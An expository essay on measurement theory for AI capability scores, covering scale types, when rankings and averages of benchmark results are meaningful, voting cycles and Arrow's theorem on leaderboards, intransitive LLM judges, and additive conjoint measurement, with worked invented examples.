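# Measurement theory and scales of AI capability

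## Scale types and what claims about AI capability require of them

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent attributes of things and what people can conclude from those numbers. It developed from efforts to measure length and weight in physics, and sensation and intelligence in psychology, and it now also applies to tests of AI systems. Developers, investors and governments use test scores to conclude that one system is better than another, that progress has sped up, or that a system is twice as capable as its predecessor. Each of these conclusions requires a different kind of scale.

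Most such scores begin as a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per item. An item is a single test question or task with a scored answer. In this invented example, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 60% |
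| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |

The benchmark score is the average of a row. Averaging discards the pattern of answers. B and C tie at 60%, although C solved the one item that none of the others solved. Outsiders often have only the average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, uses averages because item-level results are missing for many of them. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, that means one number in place of about 16,000 answers.

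Averages are less reliable when the table has gaps. Suppose testers ran A only on items 4 and 5, and B only on items 1 to 3. A would score 50% and B 100%, even though A can solve everything B can and one item more. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that rankings by simple average become steadily less accurate as the product of the share of missing answers and the gap in difficulty between items increases.

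### Four types of scale

Even a complete table does not show what its percentages can be used for. The usual way to find out comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members argued for seven years, mostly about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed accepting several kinds of measurement and distinguishing them by which transformations of the numbers leave the scale still serving its purpose. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorted quantities from AI by the same test, and the last column of the table gives its examples.

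| Scale | Permitted transformations of a value x | Everyday example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts | type of architecture |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | a hypothetical capability score from item response theory |
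| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | length | training time, energy use, number of parameters |

(Item response theory is a family of statistical models that infer an unseen ability from right and wrong answers.)

An increasing function preserves the order of values but can change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The transformation ax + b multiplies every gap by the same factor, so a gap that was twice another stays twice as large. It also moves the zero, so it doesn't preserve ratios between values. For example, 60 °C and 30 °C have a ratio of 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 140 °F and 86 °F, have a ratio of about 1.6. "Twice as much" remains true after a change of units only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the attribute.

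### Meaningful statements

Stevens concluded from this that a mean is proper only for data on an interval scale or higher. He was relaxed about enforcing such rules, since "illegal" averages of ordinal data had often led to useful results. Later writers restricted the conclusions drawn from statistics instead of the statistics themselves. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, adopts a definition from Adams and colleagues (1965), under which a statement is empirically meaningful for a scale if and only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation of that scale. Researchers may still compute a mean of any data, but the definition limits what they may then assert about the world.

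Suppose the two AI systems in family X score 10 and 60, and the two in family Y score 30 and 35. X has the higher mean, 35 against 32.5. If every score is replaced by its square root, X's scores become 3.16 and 7.75, with a mean of 5.45, and Y's become 5.48 and 5.92, with a mean of 5.70, so Y now has the higher mean. The square root is an increasing function, so on an ordinal scale the new scores are as valid as the old ones, and "X is better on average" has no meaning. "X contains both the best and the worst system" is still meaningful on an ordinal scale, because every increasing function preserves the order of the scores. On an interval scale the comparison of means is meaningful too, because the allowed transformations, ax + b with a > 0, preserve the order of the means.

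Hand notes, however, that a comparison of means holds even on an ordinal scale when one group dominates the other throughout the range. If Y had scored 5 and 35, X would have had both the better weak system and the better strong one, so no increasing function could have given Y the higher mean.

The square root has been used on real benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a system's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has, tested its methods on raw percentages and on several transformations of them, including the square root and log(s/(100 − s)). The latter spreads out scores near 0 and 100, so a rise from 89% to 99% is about six times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, though the two are equal in raw percentages. The response matrix doesn't determine which spacing is right for capability.

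### What three common claims assume

"A is better than B" needs only an ordinal scale. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which set out to study 56 benchmarks, deliberately compared only the rankings of systems across them, not the sizes of their scores. Even rankings can apparently change a lot with the prompt format. On four benchmarks that mark free-form answers by exact match to a label, the paper's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from HELM, an established set of evaluation results, probably because the two projects prompted the systems differently. On ten other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.74. Neither figure is precise, because only three systems appeared in both data sets.

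The claim that progress has accelerated compares differences, so it needs an interval scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best systems gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If the index is an interval scale, "nearly twice as fast" is meaningful, because changing the unit or the zero doesn't change the ratio of the two rates. If the index is only ordinal, the claim is meaningless. Suppose the best score rose from 100 to 116 in two years and to 146 in the next two, in line with Epoch's rates. Some increasing function turns those scores into 0, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but makes the same history a slowdown. The claim therefore depends on whether a point low on the index represents as much capability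 as a point higher up, and we can't determine that from the history of scores.

A natural unit such as the hour helps, but analysts must still choose whether to measure acceleration in that unit or in its logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, including the logarithm of the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, at which a system succeeds half the time. Hours are a ratio scale, but a horizon that doubles each year, from one hour to two to four to eight, accelerates in hours and rises at a constant rate in logarithms. Epoch's use of logarithms is therefore a stricter test, because only a shorter doubling time counts as acceleration. On that metric, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration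 in October 2024.

Saying that one AI system is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, and therefore a true zero. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) gives the example of a hospital patient who rates their pain at eight one day and four the next. We can conclude that the pain has decreased, but not that it has halved, or even that it has gone down by four.

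Few attempts have been made to find a ratio scale for AI ability. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rates the difficulty of its items by how hard they are for a reference machine, itself an AI system, to describe. If the resulting abilities formed a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should change only the unit, as converting kelvin to rankine does, without adding an offset, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. To check this, the paper correlated the abilities of twelve systems under different reference machines. A Pearson correlation alone can't establish a ratio scale, because adding an offset leaves it unchanged. One would also have to show that the line relating the two sets of abilities passes through the origin.

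### Why accuracy is not a ratio scale of capability

A system that scores 80% has solved twice as many items as one that scores 40%, but this doesn't show that it is twice as capable. People probably make that inference so easily because a percentage score has a true zero. The score is based on a count of items solved, and Stevens considered counting the foremost ratio scale.

Hand discusses a parallel case, using the amount of food an animal eats to measure its hunger. Grams of food are a ratio scale, but the logarithm of the grams would indicate hunger equally well, so as a measure of hunger the grams are ordinal at best. By contrast, the stretch of the spring in a spring balance does measure weight, because physicists have separate scales for length and weight and a law, Hooke's, that connects them. Nobody has a law that connects the share of items solved to capability. *Frequently Asked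 Questions About Level of Measurement* reproduces a later table by Stevens, from 1959, that lists "raw scores" and street numbers as examples of ordinal scales.

In the response matrix above, A solved four items and B solved three, a ratio of 1.33. If we added three items much like item 4, which A can solve and B can't, the count would become seven to three, a ratio of 2.33, though neither system had changed. If we instead added three items like item 5, C would go from trailing A to leading it six to four. The ratio therefore always depends on the choice of items, and so does the order whenever each of two systems can solve items the other can't.

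Not everyone accepts such strictness. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who used Stevens's types to design statistical software were ignoring old criticisms of the scheme and decades of newer work in data analysis. Moffat responded to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which proposed mapping the standard metrics for search engines onto evenly spaced values. He argued that unevenly spaced values are fine if there is an outside reason for each of them. For example, professorial ranks are ordinal, so an "average rank" is meaningless, but a university can replace each rank with its salary and average the salaries.

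This seems right, and it gives AI evaluation a way to support ratio claims in some cases. If every item were a paid job with a known price, the money a system earned would be a ratio scale, and the claim that one system earned twice as much as another would be true or false in the ordinary way. But the scale would measure earnings, and inferring capability from them would be as hard as before.

### Axioms or statistical models

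Two bodies of theory try to supply the missing step. The axiomatic approach, also known as representational measurement theory, begins with comparisons that people can make before they have any numbers. For example, when two rigid rods are laid side by side, one may extend beyond the other, and two rods laid end to end may match a third. Axioms state how such comparisons must behave. One axiom is that if rod a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe two problems, which are whether any assignment of numbers mirrors the comparisons (existence) and how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers (uniqueness). A representation theorem solves the first problem, and the remaining freedom defines the scale type. For rods, only the unit is free, so length has a ratio scale. AI systems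 cannot be laid end to end, so a theorist of capability has to find other comparisons that serve the same purpose.

The statistical approach begins with the response matrix. The analyst assumes that each system has an ability, usually written θ, that each item has a difficulty on the same scale, and that a fixed curve converts the difference between the two into a probability of success. The analyst then finds the abilities and difficulties that best account for the responses. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, treat all AI evaluation as this kind of inference, from observed responses to properties nobody observes directly, and criticize leaderboards for reporting scores without specifying their scale. The method handles noise and missing responses well, but the software returns a θ for every system whether or not the systems have any such attribute. With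 the axiomatic approach, the analyst can at least conclude from a violated axiom that no scale of that type exists. The scale type of a fitted θ is also unsettled. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls the choice of scale for a latent factor arbitrary, but reports that some researchers defend interval or ratio interpretations.

### Perrier's programme

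Perrier wants both approaches in a single measurement theory for AI. He considers purely axiomatic frameworks too rigid for systems this complex, and looks to statistical models to find out which attributes are there to measure. From the axiomatic side he takes a rule of disclosure. Anyone who reports a measurement would declare four things:

- the empirical system, meaning the things under measurement and the relations among them
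- the numerical system
- the mapping from the first to the second, which must give one thing at least as high a number as another exactly when it stands at least as high in the empirical order
- the transformations that leave the meaning of the numbers unchanged

This is easy to fill in for items solved. The empirical system is the four systems, ordered by how many of the five items each solved. The numerical system is the whole numbers from 0 to 5, the mapping is the count, and changing the unit is permissible. For capability, the empirical system is already a problem, because testers would have to name an observation that settles whether A is at least as capable as C, and each solved an item that the other failed. Perrier lists such incomplete orderings among the obstacles, along with systems that change during measurement and proprietary systems that outsiders can't inspect.

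Perrier also proposes that any "AI observable" must be a measurable function from the possible states of a system to the real numbers, so a vague notion such as "understanding" would need a measurement procedure before anyone compared systems on it. This requirement excludes few scoring rules, because practically any rule that a computer can run is a measurable function, including rules that track nothing of interest. The four-part declaration is the more useful idea. Perrier only sketches these proposals, in an extended abstract with no data. He neither builds nor tests a scale, and he leaves the full treatment to later work.

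### Is there a capability to measure?

An older dispute about what quantity words refer to lies behind the programme. Operationalists hold that the measuring procedure defines the attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces the view to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with a light pulse are strictly two different quantities. Realists hold that the attribute exists independently of the procedure, which can measure it incorrectly.

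Much AI evaluation is operationalist in tone. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This approach avoids arguments about hidden properties behind the scores, but it makes measurement error hard to describe. When a system gives the right answer in the wrong format and an exact-match rule marks it wrong, most people would say that the score understates what the system can do. A strict operationalist has to say that the exact-match rule and a more lenient one measure two different capabilities, and that both scores are correct.

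Perrier's position is "methodological realism". He hypothesizes that AI systems have stable latent attributes, tries to build scales for them, and counts consistent and predictive results as evidence that the attributes are real. Truong and Koyejo go further. They define validity as the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures, and they require for it that the attribute exists and causes the answers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that this commitment is hard to defend for AI systems, and proposes instead to define a capability by its place in a network of relations to other capabilities.

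*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) is the most direct attack on realism. It rejects the idea that "intelligence" is a single trait behind benchmark scores, pointing out that systems that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles are not reliably the ones that users prefer on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers. The paper proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence, and first defines generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This evidence counts against a single trait but leaves room for several.

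Their replacement also runs into the question of scales again. Expected performance depends on the chosen distribution of tasks, just as A's lead over B depended on how many items resembled item 4. And their finer measure of generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of a system's success over task difficulty h:

$$S^2=\int (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here ψ(h) is the system's expected success at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by that success. The formula squares differences in difficulty. If difficulty is only ordinal, an increasing transformation of h can change which of two systems is more general, so Dhar and colleagues need an interval scale of difficulty even after giving up the trait.

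## When AI systems can be ranked: order axioms and representation theorems

Things must be ordered before a scale can space them evenly. The standard work on when numbers can represent an order, or a richer structure, is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971. An empirical relational structure is a set of things and the observed relations among them, such as a set of AI systems and the relation "at least as capable as", written ≿. A homomorphism f assigns each thing a number so that a ≿ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b). Several things may share a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* gives the example of different rods that have the same length.

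*Basic Measurement Theory*, a 1963 survey by Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, identifies the first fundamental problem of measurement as proving a representation theorem, which guarantees that a homomorphism exists. A uniqueness theorem then establishes which other numerical assignments would work equally well.

### The simplest representation theorem

For a finite set, two axioms are enough:

- Completeness: for any a and b, either a ≿ b or b ≿ a, or both.
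- Transitivity: if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c.

To prove this, let f(a) be the number of systems x in the set, including a itself, for which a ≿ x. Suppose a ≿ b. By transitivity, a ≿ x whenever b ≿ x, so f(a) ≥ f(b). Now suppose that a ≿ b is false. By completeness b ≿ a, so f(b) ≥ f(a) by the same argument. But b is counted in f(b) and not in f(a), so f(b) > f(a). Therefore a ≿ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b).

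Any increasing function of f also represents the order. Conversely, any other representation g puts the systems in the same order with the same ties, so g is an increasing function of f. The scale is therefore ordinal. If we order the four systems in the response matrix by items solved, f gives them 4, 3, 3 and 1, which by coincidence are also the numbers of items they solved. The values 100, 3, 3 and −7 would represent the order equally well.

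Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, assigns numbers to ranked objects one at a time. The first object gets any positive number r. The second gets r + 1/2 if it ranks higher and r/2 if it ranks lower, and an object that falls between two others gets their mean. A leaderboard built this way would have the advantage that adding a new system never changes an old system's number. But the gaps between numbers would depend on the order in which systems were added, so their sizes would mean little.

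The axioms are also necessary. The ordering of numbers satisfies both, so no assignment of numbers can represent a relation that violates either. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for AI training. When there are no ties, a single reward score can reproduce a set of preferences between answers if and only if the preferences are transitive.

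### Laying rods end to end

We can measure the lengths of rods as well as rank them because we can lay rods end to end. Suppose we have many copies of a unit rod and of another rod, a. If three copies of a reach past seven units but not past eight, then a is between 7/3 and 8/3 units long. Using more copies of a narrows the range.

This procedure, called concatenation, works because rods obey further axioms. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result, adding a rod always increases the length, and enough copies of even a short rod will be longer than any other rod. These axioms, along with a few more technical ones, imply that we can assign numbers to rods so that the length of a combination is the sum of the lengths of its parts, and that the only arbitrary choice is the unit.

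Some attributes of AI systems work this way. Perrier suggests treating resource use as additive, and two jobs run one after the other use the sum of the energy each uses. Capability is harder to add. Suppose a pair of systems "solves" an item if either member does. In the response matrix, B and C each solved three items. B and a copy of B together still solve three, but B and C together solve four. Replacing the copy of B with C, which has the same score, changes the result, whereas replacing a rod with another of equal length doesn't change the combined length. Also, no number of copies of D would solve item 2. Real systems vary from run to run, so extra copies do help with items that a system sometimes solves, but not with items it never solves.

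### Two meanings of "at least as capable"

Without concatenation, a theorist can use only the order of AI systems, and whether such an order exists depends on what "at least as capable as" means.

If "at least as capable as" means "at least as good on every task", the relation is transitive but usually incomplete. Treating each item in the response matrix as a task, A is at least as capable as B and D, but neither A nor B is comparable with C, which alone solved item 5. Adding tasks doesn't help, because a new task can make comparable systems incomparable but can't make incomparable systems comparable. The count of items solved agrees with every comparison that does hold, but so does a count that includes more items like item 5 and puts C ahead of A. The relation gives no reason to prefer either count.

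Suppose instead that it means "better on most tasks". This relation is complete if there are no ties, but it may not be transitive. For example, three tasks might rank three new systems, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B on the first and third tasks, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. A representation would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

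Cycles also turn up in benchmark data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) gave each metric in HELM's MMLU results one vote. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two votes to one. Searching over combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics, the researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

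Cycles were much rarer without the speed and brevity metrics, which do not measure capability. Across all the tested combinations of systems, metrics and subjects, the majority order was transitive in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for random rankings. It was transitive in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, and in every case with three accuracy metrics. The result for three accuracy metrics is weak evidence about capability, because they were all variants of matching an answer to a key. Rankings on tasks that require different skills could differ much more.

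Gordienko and colleagues also apply a condition that rules out cycles, which the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948. The number of voters must be odd, and there must be a way to line up the systems so that each voter has one favourite position and likes systems less the further they are from it on either side. With three systems, this means one of them is never ranked last. In the example above, each of A, B and C comes last once, so no such line exists.

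### Averages and votes

Most benchmarks avoid cycles by averaging scores, since numbers can always be ordered. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this an "unspoken utilitarian" principle and proposes voting rules instead. The order an average produces depends on the chosen weights and units. Suppose each of the three tasks that produced the cycle gives 60 points to its best system, 50 to the next and 40 to the last. All three systems then average 50. Doubling the weight of the first task makes A the winner, doubling the second makes B the winner, and doubling the third makes C the winner. Marking a task out of 200 instead of 100 has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a change of unit can decide the ranking.

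Using only rankings would avoid the problem of units, but it leads to another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for turning voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks a above b, so does the result.
- The order of a and b in the result depends only on how the voters order a and b.
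- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and systems as candidates. HELM ranks systems by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a system wins across all tasks. This method violates the third condition. In their example, three systems are compared on nine tasks, and the first and second tie with ten wins each. Then a fourth system is added that loses to the second on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second now has 19 wins and the first 16, although the original three systems are still in the same order on every task.

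Gordienko and colleagues averaged each system's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity on MMLU's world history questions. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 systems. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Zhang and Hardt tested how unstable rankings could become by taking the top fifth of systems on each of eleven win-rate benchmarks and searching for the weaker systems whose addition would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some top system could move by at least half the length of the list. Benchmarks whose rankings varied more between tasks were generally less stable, with a correlation of 0.61. These are worst cases, since people don't normally add systems to a leaderboard to change the order of the others. Arrow's first condition is also stricter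 than benchmarks need, because real tasks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Still, when a benchmark covers more varied skills, its designers' choices can affect the final order more, even unintentionally.

### Cycles, noise and inconsistent judges

People also compare AI systems by voting between two answers to the same prompt. Votes vary, so researchers apply transitivity to the probability that one system beats another. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

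Cycles in a sample of votes don't show that this condition fails. If three systems are equally good, each pair's majority is effectively a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle will appear about a quarter of the time. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that in early votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), GPT-4 beat every other system selected, but the majorities did not fit any complete ranking. Near-ties among the weaker systems could produce the same pattern, so it is hard to tell from this result whether the condition fails.

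*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) accounts for sampling noise when testing whether a single score per system can explain 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 Chatbot Arena systems. Xing converted each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two systems' scores (the Bradley-Terry model), they must add up to zero around any loop of systems. Xing separated the observed log-odds into a part that such scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total (measured in weighted squares). In 2,000 simulations of votes from the best-fitting scores, noise alone produced an average remainder of 2.5%, and the remainder reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

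So the excess is probably real but small, and it needn't involve any cycle in the order. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the log-odds around the loop don't add up to zero, but the order is still transitive. Xing also notes that pooling prompts and voters can create cyclic patterns, as in Condorcet's paradox.

One of Xing's theoretical examples is more troubling for leaderboards, because the order axioms hold but the fitted scores fail to represent the order. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C. But if each pair meets equally often, the best-fitting single scores put B above A, because B beats C much more often than A does.

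Failing to find cycles also doesn't prove that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small sample will tend not to reject it. His test assumes the opposite and accepts transitivity only when the data rule out a violation in every group of three. It performed well in simulations, but it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. Chatbot Arena doesn't provide that, and Xing could use only 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

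AI judges add inconsistencies of their own. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 systems' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. One of the judges was also among the 20 systems. The researchers selected four groups of three systems and counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were intransitive. The share was between 4% and 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, and highest when the three systems were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% in every group. Much of the intransitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the answers. Reversing that order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on over 96% of instructions.

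When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 systems. A few appeared when they randomized the order instead. On single instructions, some violations of transitivity persisted even where the order of the answers made no difference, so the judge's criteria may shift from one comparison to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise found more inconsistency in language models' own preferences than sampling noise would produce, but it tested a stricter condition. Under that condition, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

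These results give little evidence of cycles among AI systems that would persist with more votes and better judges. But voters choose by whatever qualities they care about, so even a transitive order derived from their votes ranks systems by preference, which depends only partly on capability.

### What the axioms are for

Critics of representational measurement theory object that it reduces measurement to matching numbers with relations, and leaves out estimating errors and building and calibrating instruments. This is a serious objection for AI because a representation theorem takes the relation ≿ as given, while a tester has only a limited number of runs, with a particular prompt and a particular program for marking the answers. The order axioms don't determine which prompt to use, or whether a reversal between two runs was due to chance.

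Heilmann (2015), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, replies by narrowing the theory's role. He treats it as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations numbers can represent. These theorems help researchers form concepts, which is one part of measurement, and other methods can deal with error and instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly regards the main accounts of measurement as mostly complementary.

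Heilmann's interpretation fits the theorems' use in AI evaluation, which is to distinguish meanings of "more capable" and show the drawbacks of each, not to produce a capability score. "More capable" can mean better on every task, better on most tasks or better on a weighted average. The first meaning can leave systems incomparable, the second can produce cycles, and the third requires a choice of weights that someone has to defend. A developer who reports that one system is more capable than another should specify which meaning they intend.

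Rizza agrees that error and calibration lie outside the theory, but he thinks Heilmann separates the theorems from the science that prompted them. One of his examples is the psychologist Clark Hull's work on how rats' success at solving problems depends on how long they have gone without food, how much food they get as a reward and how much they have already learned. Rats' performances can't be laid end to end, as lengths can be, but experimenters can rank performance under different combinations of the three factors. If that ranking satisfies suitable axioms, it supports a separate numerical scale for each factor.

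## Equal intervals from order alone: additive conjoint measurement

In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that when two factors satisfy certain axioms, a ranking of their joint effects, such as rats' performances, is enough to put each factor on an interval scale. The economist Gérard Debreu had published a similar result in 1960. The theory, called additive conjoint measurement, refuted the physicist Norman Campbell's claim that psychological attributes could not be measured scientifically because nobody could concatenate them. Campbell was an influential member of the British committee set up in 1932. According to Luce and Suppes, critics of that period were right that the classical models of measurement mostly did not suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that psychologists could measure nothing.

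Physics has conjoint structures too. Suppose a pan balance ranks blocks of several metals in several volumes by mass. Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, points out that mass can be axiomatized through such combinations of substance and volume just as well as through combining masses on a pan. Mass is density times volume, so its logarithm is the sum of a number for the metal and a number for the volume.

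For AI, the two factors can be the system and the item class, a group of similar items. The joint effect is the success rate, the share of attempts that a system gets right. We want a number f for each system and a number g for each item class, so that a higher sum f + g always goes with a higher success rate. Then f is the system's ability and g is the items' easiness, or negative difficulty. The theory assumes only that the curve relating the sum to the success rate rises. The Rasch model, a probabilistic counterpart of the theory, also specifies the curve's shape.

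### Using item classes as a ruler

In this invented example, three systems attempt a hard class of items and an easier one:

| System | Hard class | Easier class |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 30% |
| Q | 30% | 45% |
| R | 45% | 60% |

Q does as well on the hard class as P does on the easier one, so Q's advantage over P exactly makes up for the difference in difficulty. R's advantage over Q makes up for the same difference. The two advantages are therefore equal on an additive scale, although Q's success rate on the hard class is 20 percentage points higher than P's, and R's is 15 points higher than Q's.

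P, Q and R are equally spaced, like the centimetre marks on a ruler, and theorists call them a standard sequence. Using two item classes closer in difficulty would give a more closely spaced sequence. According to Luce, David Krantz soon saw that this reduces the mathematics to the case of rods. We match the gap between two systems with a pair of item classes, then use that pair to mark off the same gap starting from another system, which takes the place of laying rods end to end.

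This is useful only if different pairs of item classes give the same result. If another pair showed that R's advantage over Q was larger than Q's over P, the spacing would depend on the choice of items.

### The axioms and the theorem

Let (a, x) ≿ (b, y) mean that system a's success rate on item class x is at least as high as system b's on class y, and let ~ mean that the two rates are equal. The main axioms are:

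- **Weak order.** The relation ≿ between combinations is complete and transitive.
- **Single cancellation, or independence.** If (a, x) ≿ (b, x) for one class x, then (a, w) ≿ (b, w) for every class w. Likewise, if (a, x) ≿ (a, y) for one system a, then (d, x) ≿ (d, y) for every system d. In other words, all item classes rank the systems in the same order, and all systems find the same classes easier.
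- **Double cancellation.** If (b, x) ≿ (a, y) and (c, y) ≿ (b, z), then (c, x) ≿ (a, z). Suppose b's advantage over a makes up for x being harder than y, and c's advantage over b makes up for y being harder than z. Then c's advantage over a must make up for x being harder than z.
- **Solvability.** For any a, x and y, there is a system b with (b, y) ~ (a, x). For any a, b and x, there is a class y with (b, y) ~ (a, x). Whatever the difference, some system or item class makes up for it exactly.
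- **The Archimedean condition.** If y is easier than x and (aᵢ₊₁, x) ~ (aᵢ, y) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then for every system b there is an n with (aₙ, x) ≿ (b, x). Enough equal steps will reach any system, however capable.

Both factors must also make some difference to the success rate. Given all this, the theorem states that there are functions f and g such that

$$(a,x)\succsim(b,y)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad f(a)+g(x)\ge f(b)+g(y)$$

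Any other pair of functions that does the same has the form αf + β and αg + γ, with α > 0. We can therefore move the zero of each scale independently, but we must change the unit of both scales by the same factor. This makes f an interval scale. These changes also preserve the ratio between a difference in ability and a difference in difficulty.

Luce explains that an additive scale requires every axiom except solvability, which he and Tukey added to make the axioms sufficient. Real benchmarks routinely violate solvability because nobody has a system at every level of ability. Later versions of the theorem require an exact match only when some available systems or item classes fall on either side of it. A missing match is not evidence against an additive scale, but a violation of single or double cancellation rules one out.

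The theorem also leaves open whether to add or multiply. We can't settle this from the success rates, because if f + g represents their order, so does the product of eᶠ and eᵍ. Progress that is steady in f accelerates in eᶠ, just as steady growth in the logarithm of a time horizon is accelerating growth in hours. When progress is steady in f, we can say under either choice that each year's gain made up for the same step in difficulty. Luce makes a similar point about special relativity, where physicists could use an additive scale for velocity but prefer one that isn't additive because it fits better with other laws.

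### A table that no additive scale fits

Suppose three systems have these success rates on three item classes:

| System | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | .20 | .35 | .60 |
| S2 | .40 | .55 | .75 |
| S3 | .50 | .80 | .90 |

Single cancellation holds because the rates rise down every column and along every row. S3 is the best system on every class, and X3 is the easiest class for every system.

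Double cancellation fails. S2 does better on X1 than S1 does on X2 (.40 against .35), and S3 does better on X2 than S2 does on X3 (.80 against .75). S3 should therefore do at least as well on X1 as S1 does on X3, but its rate is .50 against .60. To see why no additive scale can fit, write the first two comparisons as sums:

f(S2) + g(X1) > f(S1) + g(X2)

f(S3) + g(X2) > f(S2) + g(X3)

If we add the two inequalities, f(S2) and g(X2) appear on both sides and cancel, which gives the axiom its name:

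f(S3) + g(X1) > f(S1) + g(X3)

But .50 is less than .60, which requires the opposite. Converting the rates to log-odds or square roots wouldn't remove the contradiction, because every increasing transformation preserves their order.

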